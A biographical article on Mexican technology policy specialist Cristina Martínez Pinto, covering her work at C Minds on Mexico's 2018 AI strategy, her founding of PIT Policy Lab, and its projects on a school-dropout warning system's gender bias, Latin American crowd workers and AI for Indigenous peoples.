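# Cristina Martínez Pinto: career in technology policy and the founding of PIT Policy Lab

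## Education, the World Bank and C Minds: her route into AI policy

Cristina Martínez Pinto is a Mexican technology policy specialist who founded and runs PIT Policy Lab, an organisation that works on responsible AI in Latin America. Responsible AI means the design and use of AI under stated ethical and human rights standards. "PIT" stands for public interest technology, the practice of designing, using and governing digital technology for the common good. Her career is of interest mainly because she worked at one of the organisations behind Mexico's first AI strategy, in 2018, and stayed in the field after the federal government turned to other priorities. Most of the public information about her comes from short biographies on the sites of institutions she belongs to. These biographies share much of their wording, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks.

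### Education and early work

Martínez Pinto comes from Guadalajara, according to the Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Cristina Martinez Pinto*, a short profile from her student days. She earned a bachelor's degree in international relations at the Tec de Monterrey, a private Mexican university, and then a Master in Public Policy at Georgetown University in Washington. The Beeck Center's *Cristina Martínez Pinto* gives her Georgetown class year as 2017. The center is a Georgetown institute for social impact and innovation, and she now sits on its advisory board. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and the Baker Institute's *Cristina Martínez Pinto* list the same two degrees.

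The description of her guest episode on the Let's Talk AI podcast, *Leading the way in tech policy and governance*, instead lists a master's in international relations from ITAM, another Mexican university. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the Georgetown profile dates from when she was enrolled there.

Her first known job was as federal government liaison for the 2011 Pan American Games in Guadalajara, according to Let's Talk AI. The student profile mentions public-sector experience only in general terms, which is consistent with the post but does not confirm it.

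At Georgetown she concentrated on technology policy, civic engagement and social innovation. She worked as a graduate assistant on Data for Social Good, a joint initiative of the Beeck Center and the university's Massive Data Institute. The assistantship is the earliest sign in the public record of her interest in data. Neither the biographies nor her interviews from the C Minds years explain why she moved into AI in particular.

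She has also worked as a consultant at the World Bank. The Stimson Center and ITU's *Cristina Martinez Pinto*, a page on the site of the UN's telecommunications agency, give her title as "Digital Development Consultant", while the Beeck Center gives it as "Digital Transformation Consultant". Each lists only one World Bank post, so these are probably two names for the same job. The Beeck Center lists it before her time at C Minds, which suggests that it came first. None of the three gives dates, a project or a country, and the World Bank's speaker biography, *Cristina Martinez Pinto, Founder of the PIT Policy Lab*, omits the consultancy. How much of the work concerned AI, if any, is unknown.

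### C Minds and the AI for Good Lab

C Minds is a Mexican organisation founded and led by Constanza Gómez Mont (also spelled Gomez-Mont). In her World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, she calls it a "women-led think-and-do-tank" concerned with technology and society in emerging economies. Besides writing policy papers, C Minds runs pilot projects and assembles coalitions, often with governments or development banks.

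Martínez Pinto directed C Minds' AI for Good Lab, which Gómez Mont calls the AI for Good Policy Lab. Gómez Mont credits the lab with a 2018 government white paper on AI and with co-founding a national coalition and fAIr Jalisco, a "living lab" for trying out AI in social policy. She also says C Minds helped develop fAIr LAC, a regional initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). Gómez Mont does not say what each staff member contributed, and no source gives the dates of Martínez Pinto's directorship, so the whole list should not be attributed to her.

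Martínez Pinto discussed the work in a couple of interviews at the time. In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Benefit Everyone in Latin America*, an article by the innovation consultancy Opinno, she described C Minds' method as a mix of public policy, scalable pilots, training and what she called the strengthening of ecosystems, with the aim of "an inclusive 4th Industrial Revolution". The article is more specific than she was about the problems the work was meant to address, mentioning children leaving school early and young people in conflict with the law. It also names the IDB among the partners. One of PIT Policy Lab's own projects later dealt with school dropout.

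Much of the interview concerned women in AI. Martínez Pinto argued that the region needed more women and people from minority groups with the technical skills to build AI systems. She also thought women brought a complementary perspective to public policy and should hold more leading positions in it. She believed C Minds could find such women, make their work visible and get them "a place at the table". She was speaking for her employer in general terms and gave no results from any pilot.

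### Publications before PIT Policy Lab

Martínez Pinto's clearest authorship credit is *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020), for which the IDB lists her third of four authors. The report surveys what the region was already doing with AI for social purposes and includes snapshots of 12 countries. It was one of the first steps of fAIr LAC, an initiative in which the IDB and its partners run pilots in social services and produce tools meant to guarantee minimum standards for data and models. C Minds had worked with the IDB on the initiative's design, so the report is better read as groundwork for it than as an outside assessment.

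Her part in the 2018 report on an AI strategy for Mexico is less clear. C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights produced it, and she spoke about it publicly as director of the AI for Good Lab. An OECD bibliography lists it under Martinho-Truswell "et al.", which doesn't show whether she was one of the other authors.

Let's Talk AI also credits her as co-author of *Leveraging the Power of Artificial Intelligence for the Borderplex Region*, a report Microsoft commissioned about an area on the Mexico-United States border. The description doesn't give the report's date. The same text appears to have her degree wrong, so the credit needs checking against the report.

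### Mexico's 2018 AI strategy

The 2018 report was part of a larger effort. The fullest account of that effort is *Mexico the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy*, which traces events from 2017 onwards. It was written by two people close to the work, Enrique Zapata, then at the Latin American development bank CAF, and Gómez Mont, who was running C Minds. They judge the results favourably, but their chronology is useful.

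In 2017 the Mexican government decided to start a national conversation about AI and to work out which foreign examples to follow. The first step was a study of how ready the country was for AI. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say the Mexican and British governments commissioned it jointly, with money from the UK's Prosperity Fund. Malta Business Weekly, which interviewed Martínez Pinto while Malta was preparing its own AI strategy, names only the British Embassy as the client.

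The team first mapped the main actors in government, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society, then interviewed experts from each group about obstacles and opportunities. The Malta article puts the number of interviews at 68, while Zapata and Gomez-Mont mention more than 80 experts. Perhaps the larger figure includes people who contributed in other ways.

The recommendations fell into five areas. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from a George Washington University project on data governance, lists the main proposals:

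- **Government and public services:** an AI steering group, and an Office for AI to help carry out the strategy across departments.
- **Research and development:** a national AI research centre, changes to intellectual property law, and a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies could share data.
- **Skills and education:** AI training and certificates for civil servants, computational learning in schools, and more master's and doctoral programmes.
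- **Data infrastructure:** continued open data, datasets that represent Mexico properly, and updated privacy law.
- **Ethics and regulation:** a Mexican AI ethics council, and a review of competition law to take account of the value of data.

The Office of the President launched the strategy itself in March 2018 with civil society and universities. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, Mexico was the first country in Latin America to have an AI strategy and among the first ten in the world. The strategy set out five actions. The government would set up an AI subcommission with members from outside government, document how industry and public bodies were using AI, and put the report's medium- and long-term recommendations out for public consultation. It would also represent Mexico on AI in international forums and try to keep the work going through changes of administration.

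Malta Business Weekly dates the report to June 2018, three months after the strategy it supposedly informed. The government presumably had the findings before the full text was published, since one of the strategy's five actions refers to the report's recommendations. The two documents are easy to confuse, and DataGovHub treats the report as the strategy itself.

Some of this happened. Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that the recommendations had led to an AI subcommission inside the federal commission for electronic government, and to a coalition called IA2030Mx. The government also published general principles for AI and a risk assessment tool for autonomous systems in the public sector.

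### IA2030Mx and the national agenda

Martínez Pinto's biographies credit her with co-founding IA2030Mx, a coalition formed in 2018. It brought together institutions from several sectors to draw up a fuller national agenda than the government's five actions. Sources differ slightly on who started it. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, describes it as a "citizen coalition" with nine founding institutions. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched it in partnership with outside bodies, and they put the initial number at ten. They do not break that figure down, but they may be counting the government as the tenth.

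The coalition's founders were nine institutions, including C Minds. The Stimson Center, ITU and the Beeck Center write that Martínez Pinto co-founded it. She ran the part of C Minds that dealt with AI, so they most likely mean that she helped set up the coalition on C Minds' behalf. In the Malta interview, she said only that the coalition was "cofounded and co-led by C Minds". None of the sources describes what she personally did in it.

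The coalition first ran a national survey on AI, which, she told Malta Business Weekly, drew over 1,500 respondents from every state in Mexico. In late 2019 it began to develop recommendations from the bottom up, through six working groups chaired by C Minds. Five covered roughly the same topics as the 2018 report: ethics; governance and public services; research and development; skills and education; and data, infrastructure and cybersecurity. The sixth was for Mexicans living abroad. By the time Zapata and Gomez-Mont wrote their account, during the pandemic, more than 110 institutions were taking part.

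The result was the *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial*, which the OECD dates to 2020. It was meant as an action plan for government, universities, civil society and industry to use AI to make companies more competitive and reduce inequality. The coalition had no power to make a government adopt its recommendations.

### What became of the strategy and the agenda

Mexico elected a new administration in 2018, replacing the government that had launched the strategy. Zapata and Gomez-Mont concede that much of the federal work on digital policy then stopped as priorities shifted. According to an advisory recommendation on the website of the IFT, the federal telecommunications institute, none of the actions that the new administration had planned for its digital strategy provided for the design of AI policy.

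In the Malta interview, Martínez Pinto named "the change in administrations" at federal and local level as the main challenge to creating a strategy and then maintaining it. She thought that success depended on having champions for AI among public servants and legislators. The interview is undated, but she gave it after the coalition had published its survey, so she may well have been describing something that had already happened rather than predicting it.

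The OECD entry still lists the agenda as "active", with an estimated budget of €120,000 a year, and includes a National AI Alliance among the bodies responsible for carrying it out. That label shows little about government policy, because the coalition's own board writes the progress reports and the results of its evaluation are not public. The objectives in the entry also repeat the five actions of the March 2018 strategy almost word for word, so the database seems to have merged the government's programme with the coalition's.

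Later attempts to establish a permanent government body for AI policy had also made little progress. Flores, in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, describes an October 2023 bill to create a Mexican agency that would write and carry out a national AI strategy under a 14-member board chaired by the president. The bill had not completed the legislative process when Flores wrote. IA2030Mx was continuing in the meantime, and Flores credits it with encouraging research and training but notes that the universities involved struggled to find stable funding.

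In the most recent assessment, *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes*, Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid (2026) conclude that Mexico has no official, comprehensive AI strategy, and they blame much of this on digital policies that stop and restart with each six-year presidential term. Brazil and Chile, by contrast, have well-defined strategies that they are now updating. Mexico does better on some other measures, including the availability of public data.

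Mexico's fall in the government AI readiness index compiled by Oxford Insights is popular evidence for the decline, but it is weaker than it seems. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that Mexico fell from 22nd in 2018 to 68th. But the readiness figures that Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues take from the 2018 report come from a ranking of only 35 countries. If the 22nd place is from that ranking too, some of the drop reflects a longer list of countries. The stronger evidence is that, eight years after the first strategy, researchers still could not find a national one in force.

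## The founding of PIT Policy Lab and how it works

According to the Beeck Center, Martínez Pinto founded PIT Policy Lab during the COVID-19 pandemic as the first spin-out from C Minds. By then the federal government had largely stopped working on AI policy. The lab's best-documented government work has been with one state, Guanajuato, and much of its known funding came from foreign development agencies.

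### Founding date, legal form and staff

The Beeck Center gives no founding year, but the lab existed by 2021. In *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Practice*, an article for the Social Innovations Journal, Martínez Pinto writes that the lab worked with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, from 2021 to 2023. She also cites a 2021 paper she wrote with Elina Castillo Jiménez on the responsible use of technology in Latin America and the Caribbean. The paper is weaker evidence for the date, because she lists the publisher as GuIA and the lab could have added the paper to its website later. These dates put the founding in 2020 or 2021.

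It isn't clear what the spin-out involved. C Minds may have handed over projects, staff or money, or "spin-out" may just mean that one of its directors left on good terms to start her own organisation.

The lab looks more like a consultancy than a charity. *SATPE* (Ricaurte and Nájera, 2024), a report for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, describes it as a private organisation that offers consulting on public policy and digital technology. VC4A, a platform for start-ups, lists it as a consulting venture in Mexico City in its profile *PIT Policy Lab Enabling possible futures*. It is unclear from either description whether the lab is legally a company or a non-profit, and grants funded at least two of its main projects.

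Published credits name five people at the lab, including its founder. *Hoja de ruta hacia el desarrollo e implementación ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) lists its two lead authors, Tróchez Ardila and Aparicio González, as senior consultants there. A paper on crowd work (small paid tasks done through online platforms) by De los Santos, Savage and colleagues lists Luz Elena González and Tatiana Telles alongside Martínez Pinto. These names come from separate projects and aren't a full staff list, but they suggest a small core team that finds partners for each project. Ricaurte also co-wrote the crowd-work paper, so she describes the lab as someone who has worked with it.

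### What "public interest technology" means

Martínez Pinto defines public interest technology as an opportunity for people from different professions, with or without technical skills, to use digital technology for the common good. She says human rights should guide how people design, build and deploy the technology, and that its use should be based on diversity, equity and inclusion. According to her, the field is most established in the United States, with newer initiatives in countries such as Spain, New Zealand, Brazil and Mexico.

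Public interest technology work predates the term. Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025), in *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, point to earlier examples such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group founded in 1990. The term caught on after 2016, when five foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, set up $18 million in grants for such projects. A university network followed in 2019, with support from Ford, the Hewlett Foundation and the think tank New America, and at least 63 American institutions had joined it by 2024. One of Knodel and colleagues' interviewees credited lawyers with the "public interest" framing, which has a precedent in public interest law.

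Knodel and colleagues did their study at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which itself employs public interest technologists. They interviewed 11 senior practitioners in 2021 and discussed the findings with a group of 20 in August 2023. They concluded that the field "remains both defined and plagued by its expansiveness". Civil society groups took up the label easily because it rules out so little. But outsiders often don't know the job exists, and people who want to do it have no obvious course of study or career path. The practitioners wanted a closer community and more money for professional development.

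Martínez Pinto's definition is open to the same criticism. It would cover a software engineer, a lawyer or someone writing a literature review, and it leaves open who decides what the common good is. The human rights condition limits the purpose of the work but doesn't really limit what kind of work counts. This breadth has probably suited her, since her degrees are in international relations and public policy. She also seems to have noticed the problem. In 2023, when she had been running an organisation named after the field for at least a year, she held a fellowship from IREX, an American organisation. According to her IREX profile from that year, she hoped to learn how the field differed from civic technology and the open government movement, and what tied its parts together.

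The study provides less evidence about Latin America, however. Eight of the 11 interviewees and 15 of the 20 people in the group discussion were based in the United States, and only one interviewee was in Mexico. The researchers started from their own organisation's contacts and looked for people who had already succeeded, so they did not hear from anyone who had tried to enter the field and failed.

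In an earlier report that Knodel and colleagues cite, some practitioners made a different complaint, closer to the lab's concerns. They associated the term with a top-down field that was mostly white and male, centred on Washington and driven by funders. The lab says in its VC4A profile that it aims to "democratize" public interest technology so that people in the Global South can access the field's funding and professional opportunities.

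### Ways of working and the PIT 101 course

The World Economic Forum's *PIT Policy Lab* lists the lab's activities as practical research, policy insights, drafting pilot programmes, and developing responsible technology products and services. This is similar to the mix of policy, pilots and training that Martínez Pinto described when she worked at C Minds. A single project often combines several of these activities. For example, the lab's crowd-work project produced interviews with workers, recommendations for platforms and a software prototype.

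The lab also offers PIT 101, a course with 40 hours of material for educational institutions. It covers trends in emerging technology, the problems of governing it, and "policy entrepreneurship", all from a Global South perspective. It is unclear how many institutions have used the course.

The best account of how the lab gives policy advice is the 2024 Guanajuato AI roadmap, which it produced with the state's innovation institute and UNESCO's office in Mexico. The team followed a similar procedure to the one used for the 2018 national report. It mapped the organisations and people who mattered to AI in the state, consulted them by sector, and grouped its recommendations under five headings: skills, digital literacy, regulation, public awareness and collaboration.

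The consultation consisted mainly of four workshops in July and August 2024, with 60 participants in all. Each included a talk on ethical AI in a particular sector, with examples of its use, after which participants discussed the problems and opportunities they saw. Government participants reported that most of their departments' rules were not specific to AI, and that there were no ethical criteria for public purchases of AI.

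The document uses this material to propose a three-phase plan. The state would first hold forums, provide training and run pilot projects, then set up ethics committees and rules for managing data, and finally create an observatory to record how public bodies use AI. The document is meant as a basis for a full state AI strategy, which would still need to be included in the government's formal planning.

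Tróchez Ardila and colleagues are fairly open about the exercise's limits, including a tight schedule and the difficulty of choosing representative participants. They report a gender balance, but their figures are 21 women and 39 men. Their list of participating organisations has headings for academia, business and government but none for civil society, which they recommend involving more in the eventual strategy. This seems the most important gap for a lab that wants technology to serve the public, because people affected by government AI systems had little part in the plan.

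It is too early to tell how much difference the roadmap has made. The OECD's *Roadmap Toward the Development and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Guanajuato* (2026), an entry in its policy database, lists early results that include 8,236 public servants trained in AI and an agreement with Microsoft to train 100,000 people. These figures come from the state and count activity, so they don't show whether departments now use AI more responsibly or how much of the training would have happened without the roadmap. The entry lists larger pilots in public services among the effects still to come.

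### How a project comes together

At least two of the lab's projects began with a funder's call for proposals. In autumn 2021 USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency, opened a competition for ways to deal with gender bias in AI. According to *Introducing Winners of USAID's Equitable AI Challenge*, published by Digital Frontiers, the programme that ran the competition, USAID picked 28 semi-finalists and brought them together online in February 2022 to improve their ideas and find partners. The lab formed a consortium there with Itad, Athena Infonomics and Women in Digital Transformation.

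The consortium won a grant to work with Guanajuato's education ministry on an AI system that flags students at risk of dropping out. Digital Frontiers counts four winners in April 2022, while Martínez Pinto and AidData, another winner, count five. Perhaps USAID added one later. Itad's *USAID's Equitable AI Challenge* (2022) dates the work from September 2022 to April 2023. Its products included an ethics guide and a checklist for officials, which the lab put on its website. The 2024 roadmap cites the guide in a passage on how government departments manage the risks of AI.

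The crowd-work project came through the A+ Alliance, a feminist coalition that funds AI research with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre. *Incubating Feminist AI* (2021), the coalition's first call for proposals, set out a competition in stages. Nine teams a year would write papers, three would go on to build prototypes, and one would run a pilot. Each team needed two lead researchers from different disciplines, both based in the Global South. The lab joined in the second round, with research groups at the National Autonomous University of Mexico and Northeastern University in Boston, and an organisation called Puentech Lab.

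Both calls were about gender, which helps explain why so much of the lab's known work is too. Martínez Pinto had already argued for more women in AI while at C Minds, so she probably chose calls that suited her interests rather than changing direction to get the money. But the funders decided which kinds of project were possible and how long they could last.

### Money beyond the first grant

These grants were modest. AidData received $133,000 for a project of about a year. The amount for the Guanajuato project is not public, but a similar sum would have been split between four organisations. The A+ Alliance's 2021 call offered 8,000 Canadian dollars for a paper and 75,000 for a prototype. At those rates, the crowd-work team would have received 83,000 Canadian dollars, split between several partners, for more than two years of work, although the terms may have changed by the second round.

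In her Social Innovations Journal article, Martínez Pinto writes that organisations led by women from the Global South, or by minority or underrepresented groups, struggle to find the financing "beyond seed funding" that they need to follow up existing projects. An IREX profile also lists finance as her "top business challenge" in 2023, but doesn't specify whether the difficulty was raising money, managing it, or both.

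The crowd-work project fits her description. *Incubating Feminist AI* (2025), the A+ Alliance's summary of the programme's results, lists it among four projects that stopped at the prototype stage. Five others became pilots, and at least two of those, both Argentine, found more money. One, which extracts data on gender violence from court rulings, won support from the McGovern Foundation, and the other, on bias in language software, received a Mozilla award. Feminist projects in Latin America can therefore cross the gap, but these two were already pilots, and it may be easier to raise money for something already in use.

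USAID, one of the few funders publicly connected to the lab, closed in 2025. The Guanajuato project had ended two years earlier, so the closure can't have interrupted it, but it is unclear whether the lab lost any other work. Martínez Pinto's Baker Institute biography, which includes honours from 2025, doesn't mention the closure and still describes her as the lab's founder and CEO.

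## Three projects: school dropout, crowd workers and Indigenous peoples

The USAID grant paid for the lab to help review an AI system that Guanajuato was already building, but in the other two projects, on crowd work and Indigenous peoples, the lab helped produce something new.

### SATPE, the dropout warning system

Around 40,000 students leave school in Guanajuato each year, according to *Educational Trajectories*, an OECD entry in which the state's education ministry describes its own work. The ministry had been merging its student databases, and it brought in the World Bank to help build SATPE, the Early Action System for School Permanence, to identify students at risk of dropping out.

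According to Ricaurte and Nájera, the system uses a machine-learning model, XGBoost, trained on past records to identify patterns that tend to come before a student drops out. The model uses 16 variables to estimate each current student's risk as a percentage. The system then converts the percentage into a traffic-light rating, with red for the highest risk, yellow for some risk and green for none. The data come from school records, a state register of schools, a survey of learning and information about teachers. Schools get a list of the students at highest risk and a framework for deciding how to respond.

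The technology company Antenalabs developed the model for the prototype, and the World Bank gave technical help and evaluated the work. Accounts differ on which students the system covers. Itad mentions higher education and Athena Infonomics' *Equitable AI in Education* mentions high schools, while Ricaurte and Nájera, who filed records requests with the state, found it in public junior high schools. They are probably right, since they also report how many schools used it: half of the state's 1,342 public junior high schools in 2022–2023, and all of them the year after.

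### The 4% gender bias

The ministry began training the model in the second half of 2022, around the time the lab and its three partners started work. They tested it with AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit that measures whether a model treats groups differently and offers ways to correct the bias. According to Martínez Pinto, the team found and mitigated a 4% gender bias in which the model wrongly classed girls as "not at risk".

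The meaning of the 4% is unclear. Itad's *Promoting more equitable and ethical AI use* (2024) describes it as four in every 100 at-risk girls whom the system would have missed. Athena Infonomics writes "up to 4%". None of these accounts names the fairness measure, gives a figure for boys or reports the result after correction.

Suppose, for example, that 100 girls and 100 boys will drop out unless someone helps them, and that the system flags 80 of the boys but only 76 of the girls. It gives the school no reason to check on the 20 boys and 24 girls it misses. The gap of four percentage points is a bias against girls, which fairness researchers would call a difference in "equal opportunity".

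But the 4% could also mean that the system missed four in every 100 at-risk girls, which is the literal meaning of Itad's wording. SATPE would then be remarkably accurate, and it would be biased only if it missed a smaller share of at-risk boys. Or the share of all girls the system flagged may have been four percentage points lower than the share of all boys, which might not be an error if girls in Guanajuato leave school less often. The gap in missed students seems the most likely meaning because it is both an error and a difference between the sexes.

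The number of girls affected was probably modest. Ricaurte and Nájera report that 154,677 girls attended the state's junior high schools and that the dropout rate at that level was 3.1%. If girls left at the average rate, roughly 4,800 dropped out each year, and 4% of them is about 190.

Martínez Pinto later gave a very different number in *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* (2025), an article by the news site SciDev.Net. She says there that the tool revealed the misidentification of 4,000 young people at risk of dropping out. This can't be the same finding, because if 4,000 girls were 4% of those at risk, 100,000 girls would be at risk, about two-thirds of all the girls in the state's junior high schools. She may have been counting errors of every kind, for both sexes, or the number may have changed as it was repeated. The 4% figure has better support, since three members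 of the consortium give it.

Itad writes that, with the correction, the consortium "prevented 4% of at-risk girls from being missed", which implies that the gap closed completely. A second measurement would make that claim more convincing. Corrections of this kind also often have a drawback. In the invented example, the ministry could catch the four extra girls by lowering the score at which the system flags a girl, but it would then also flag some girls who were never going to leave.

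After the consortium's project ended, the ministry also adjusted the model and added new data for 2023–2024, so the bias could have returned. The consortium had trained the ministry's technical staff to use the toolkit, so they could have checked for bias, but no account reports whether they did.

Martínez Pinto told SciDev.Net that the technical team was all men and that nobody was asking the relevant questions. This could explain why the gap went unnoticed, but not how it arose.

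### The ethics guide, the checklist and their effects

The consortium published an ethics guide and a checklist in July 2023. The guide is for officials who may know little about AI, and explains the technology and its ethical problems at national, state and municipal level. It includes case studies, a glossary, a literature review and questions for readers to ask about their own systems. The checklist is more practical, and takes policymakers and technical teams through six phases, from the legal basis for a system to what the system should do. Its questions cover data, design and who makes the final decision.

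Beyond the gender test, the consortium advised governments to consult the people an AI system affects, set common criteria for data and AI projects, measure results and keep humans involved in decisions. It also wanted ethics included in existing policies on AI and personal data.

Itad presents this as a move beyond the ministry's initial focus on privacy, but Ricaurte and Nájera found gaps in the privacy arrangements as well. The ministry relied on a general notice it already gave parents when it collected school records. It didn't think it needed a new one for a system that would use those records to score their children.

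Some evidence suggests that people used the materials. Martínez Pinto writes that the ministry's leaders were applying them across their projects and planned to introduce teachers to AI ethics. The state's 2024 AI roadmap cites the guide, but this is weak evidence of wider use because the lab helped write the roadmap. The consortium also presented its findings to officials from four Indian states. None of this shows that a department changed a system because of the checklist.

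There is also no evidence that SATPE reduced dropout. Ricaurte and Nájera state that the system itself "has not contributed to reducing school dropout", but they give no figures, and their study relied on documents and three interviews, so it did not measure the system's impact. The officials they interviewed thought that the system had at least made school managers more aware of the problem. A better test was possible, because in the first year the state divided the schools into a group that acted on the warnings and a control group. Ricaurte and Nájera mention official reports on the programme but no comparison of the two groups' dropout rates.

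Even an unbiased warning system has limits. Critics whom Ricaurte and Nájera cite argue that the state's wider education programme neglects poverty, family violence and mental health.

According to Ricaurte and Nájera, the lab's role was to coordinate the document on preventing gender bias. Athena Infonomics led the event for Indian officials. The partners describe the fairness test as joint work, so it isn't clear who ran it. Nothing suggests that Martínez Pinto did the technical part herself.

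### La Independiente

The crowd-work project dealt with people who label data for AI systems, transcribe recordings and moderate content. Venezuelans made up 75% of the workforce on the main AI crowd-work platforms after 2018, according to PIT Policy Lab's summary of the project, *Incorporación de la perspectiva de género en el trabajo colectivo de IA*.

*La Independiente* (De Los Santos, García and colleagues, 2023) describes the research and the resulting software. The research began with a 60-question survey in Spanish of 60 workers from 12 countries on Toloka, a crowd-work platform. Respondents valued working from home at flexible hours and wanted to learn from other workers' experience. Translation apps were also common, with 63% relying on them. Martínez Pinto adds that 75% of the women did this work on top of caring for their families.

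The paper describes most of the survey's respondents as women, while the lab's summary describes all 60 as women. The paper also claims that its studies showed most Latin American crowd workers to be women, but the survey can't show that if the team surveyed only women. According to the lab's summary, women make up one in five of the region's crowd workers. The survey is useful evidence of what some women on Toloka wanted, but weak evidence of how many women do crowd work.

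The team then held design sessions with workers from Upwork, a freelance platform. It chose people in jobs that generative AI might displace, such as translation and data entry, showed them what ChatGPT could do and asked each for at least one idea. Three tools followed:

- **A profile plug-in:** the worker fills in a form about strengths and experience, and GPT-4 writes a short biography to show to clients.
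- **An interview plug-in:** a multilingual AI coach helps the worker prepare to talk to a client.
- **La Independiente itself:** a platform where workers share their skills and experiences and ask an assistant for advice.

To build the assistant, the team collected about 2,000 sample questions through Toloka, labelled each as being about other workers, crowd-work platforms or anything else, and used them to train a classifier that sorts new questions. If someone asks for a worker with a certain skill, the assistant turns the request into a list of numbers, compares it with the stored profiles and suggests the three closest. If the question is about a task or platform, it searches workers' comments, and it uses ChatGPT for everything else. Around 100 Toloka users supplied the starting data, so nearly all the comments were about Toloka.

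In its announcement *Prototype*, the funder A+ Alliance had promised an assistant with the personality of Latin American heroines. The paper doesn't mention this feature.

The policy part of the project was an online forum on July 26 and 27, 2023, with 40 people on the first day and 26 on the second. Participants discussed unequal pay, discrimination and the shortage of women in technology. The paper supports these points mainly with earlier research, such as a study of pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rather than its own survey.

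The paper recommends that platforms review pay regularly, explain how much each task pays, and give workers a proper way to report harassment. Clients should take a short course on equity before joining, and those with a record of fair hiring could earn lower fees or a badge on their profile. Platforms could pair workers with experienced women as mentors. The paper doesn't report that any platform agreed to these measures.

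The paper also doesn't measure any benefit to workers, such as changes in earnings, hours or success with clients, and it gives no accuracy score for the assistant. The conclusion states that the tools "facilitate their work", but registration wasn't yet open to workers, so few can have used the platform for real jobs. The section titled "Cognitive Walkthrough", normally the name for a test in which evaluators go through a product step by step, describes the policy forum. The team planned a pilot that might have answered some of these questions, but the project stopped at the prototype stage.

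Later research by two of the same authors raises doubts about the design. Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, surveyed 100 Toloka workers in 16 countries, half of them men. These workers also felt isolated and wanted more connection, but they doubted the quality of other people's work, resisted collaboration and preferred gender-neutral tools. The women in the earlier survey may have had different preferences from those of this mixed group, but a platform that depends on workers trusting one another's advice would still need to address these doubts.

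Martínez Pinto is the fifth of the paper's nine authors. The paper doesn't describe each author's role, but the lab planned the smart tool around the expertise of Saiph Savage, a computer scientist at Northeastern. The two university groups were to run the platform after the prototype stage. The A+ Alliance names the lab as the forum's organiser. Most likely the universities built the software and Martínez Pinto's team handled the policy work.

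### The UNESCO paper on AI and Indigenous peoples

Martínez Pinto's contribution is easiest to see in the UNESCO paper, *Inteligencia Artificial centrada en los Pueblos Indígenas* (González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto, 2023), which has only two authors. They are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did more. The other author is evidently Luz Elena González, her colleague at the lab. UNESCO's offices in Montevideo and Mexico commissioned the paper, and ten other people, including one from C Minds, gave material or technical comments. Martínez Pinto calls it the first paper in Spanish on the subject with a focus on Latin America and the Caribbean.

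The paper is based on a literature review and a survey of existing AI projects on Indigenous culture and languages. According to the paper, poverty and poor internet access keep many Indigenous people from learning the skills to build AI, so outsiders build the systems, using their own assumptions and often unsuitable data. They may also take data without permission. The paper's example is OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, which the company trained on 680,000 hours of online audio without the consent of the Indigenous peoples whose languages it included.

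Consultation would help, but it can still leave outsiders to decide what to build. In their paper, González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto borrow a distinction from Roberto Múkaro Borrero, a Taíno leader from Puerto Rico, between projects for, with and by Indigenous peoples. They favour projects by Indigenous peoples, and argue that communities should choose the subjects, set the values and decide how far a project may go. Communities should also control their own data, including the right not to share it. This conflicts with the usual push for open data, and González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto want researchers to combine the two sets of principles.

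In the paper's strongest case, a team in Mexico planned a chatbot for interpreters of Indigenous languages but decided not to finish the project after holding three workshops with them. The team found that the chatbot needed a close community, which the interpreters did not form, and leadership from outside the group taking part. It concluded that AI was not the solution. The case is good evidence for involving people early, but it also shows that Indigenous leadership can't be assumed just because a project needs it.

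Some of the other examples fit the argument less well. Researchers from universities in Spain and Ecuador interviewed 299 people and used a neural network to measure how much their cultural identities differed, with the Waorani people of the Amazon as the main case. The paper repeats the researchers' suggestion that governments could use the tool as a "cultural thermometer" to judge the effects of policy. The communities helped to validate the tool, but outsiders designed it, and the passage doesn't discuss what a government might do with a score for how Indigenous someone is.

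The language projects were mostly small experiments. One team trained translation systems for five Mexican languages on 985 phrases and said the results weren't good enough to use on their own.

The paper recommends that companies create spaces where Indigenous communities can build technology themselves, and hire teams with experience of working with these communities. It recommends that governments improve access to technology and start discussions on rules for Indigenous data. It suggests that Indigenous organisations identify technical leaders in their communities and work with open-source groups to produce more online material in their languages. It also includes a directory of Indigenous organisations to make contact easier. Many of the proposals are quite general, with no budget or deadline.

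A literature review was a reasonable way to introduce the subject to Spanish-speaking readers, but the existing literature was largely academic and often written by the developers of the tools. The review found no figures for the share of Indigenous people in Latin America's technology workforce, so it used figures from the United States and Canada. The paper acknowledges that many of its ethical principles also came from Indigenous groups in wealthier countries.

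The paper's method can't establish what Indigenous communities in the region want from AI. In *Shaping the Future*, Le Fevre Cervini describes the paper as a collaboration involving Indigenous communities, but the credits don't really support this. They include academics, UNESCO staff, policy specialists and a contributor from FILAC, a regional development fund for Indigenous peoples, but name no individual community. By Borrero's distinction, the paper is closer to a project for Indigenous peoples than to one by them.

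## Fellowships, advisory posts and her current role

As of July 2026, Martínez Pinto still led the lab as founder and CEO. She was also a nonresident scholar at the Claudio X. González Center for the U.S. and Mexico, part of the Baker Institute, a public policy institute at Rice University in Houston. Nonresident scholars usually have a main job elsewhere, as she does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* (Sánchez García, Aparicio González and colleagues, 2026), a working paper she co-wrote, lists both positions.

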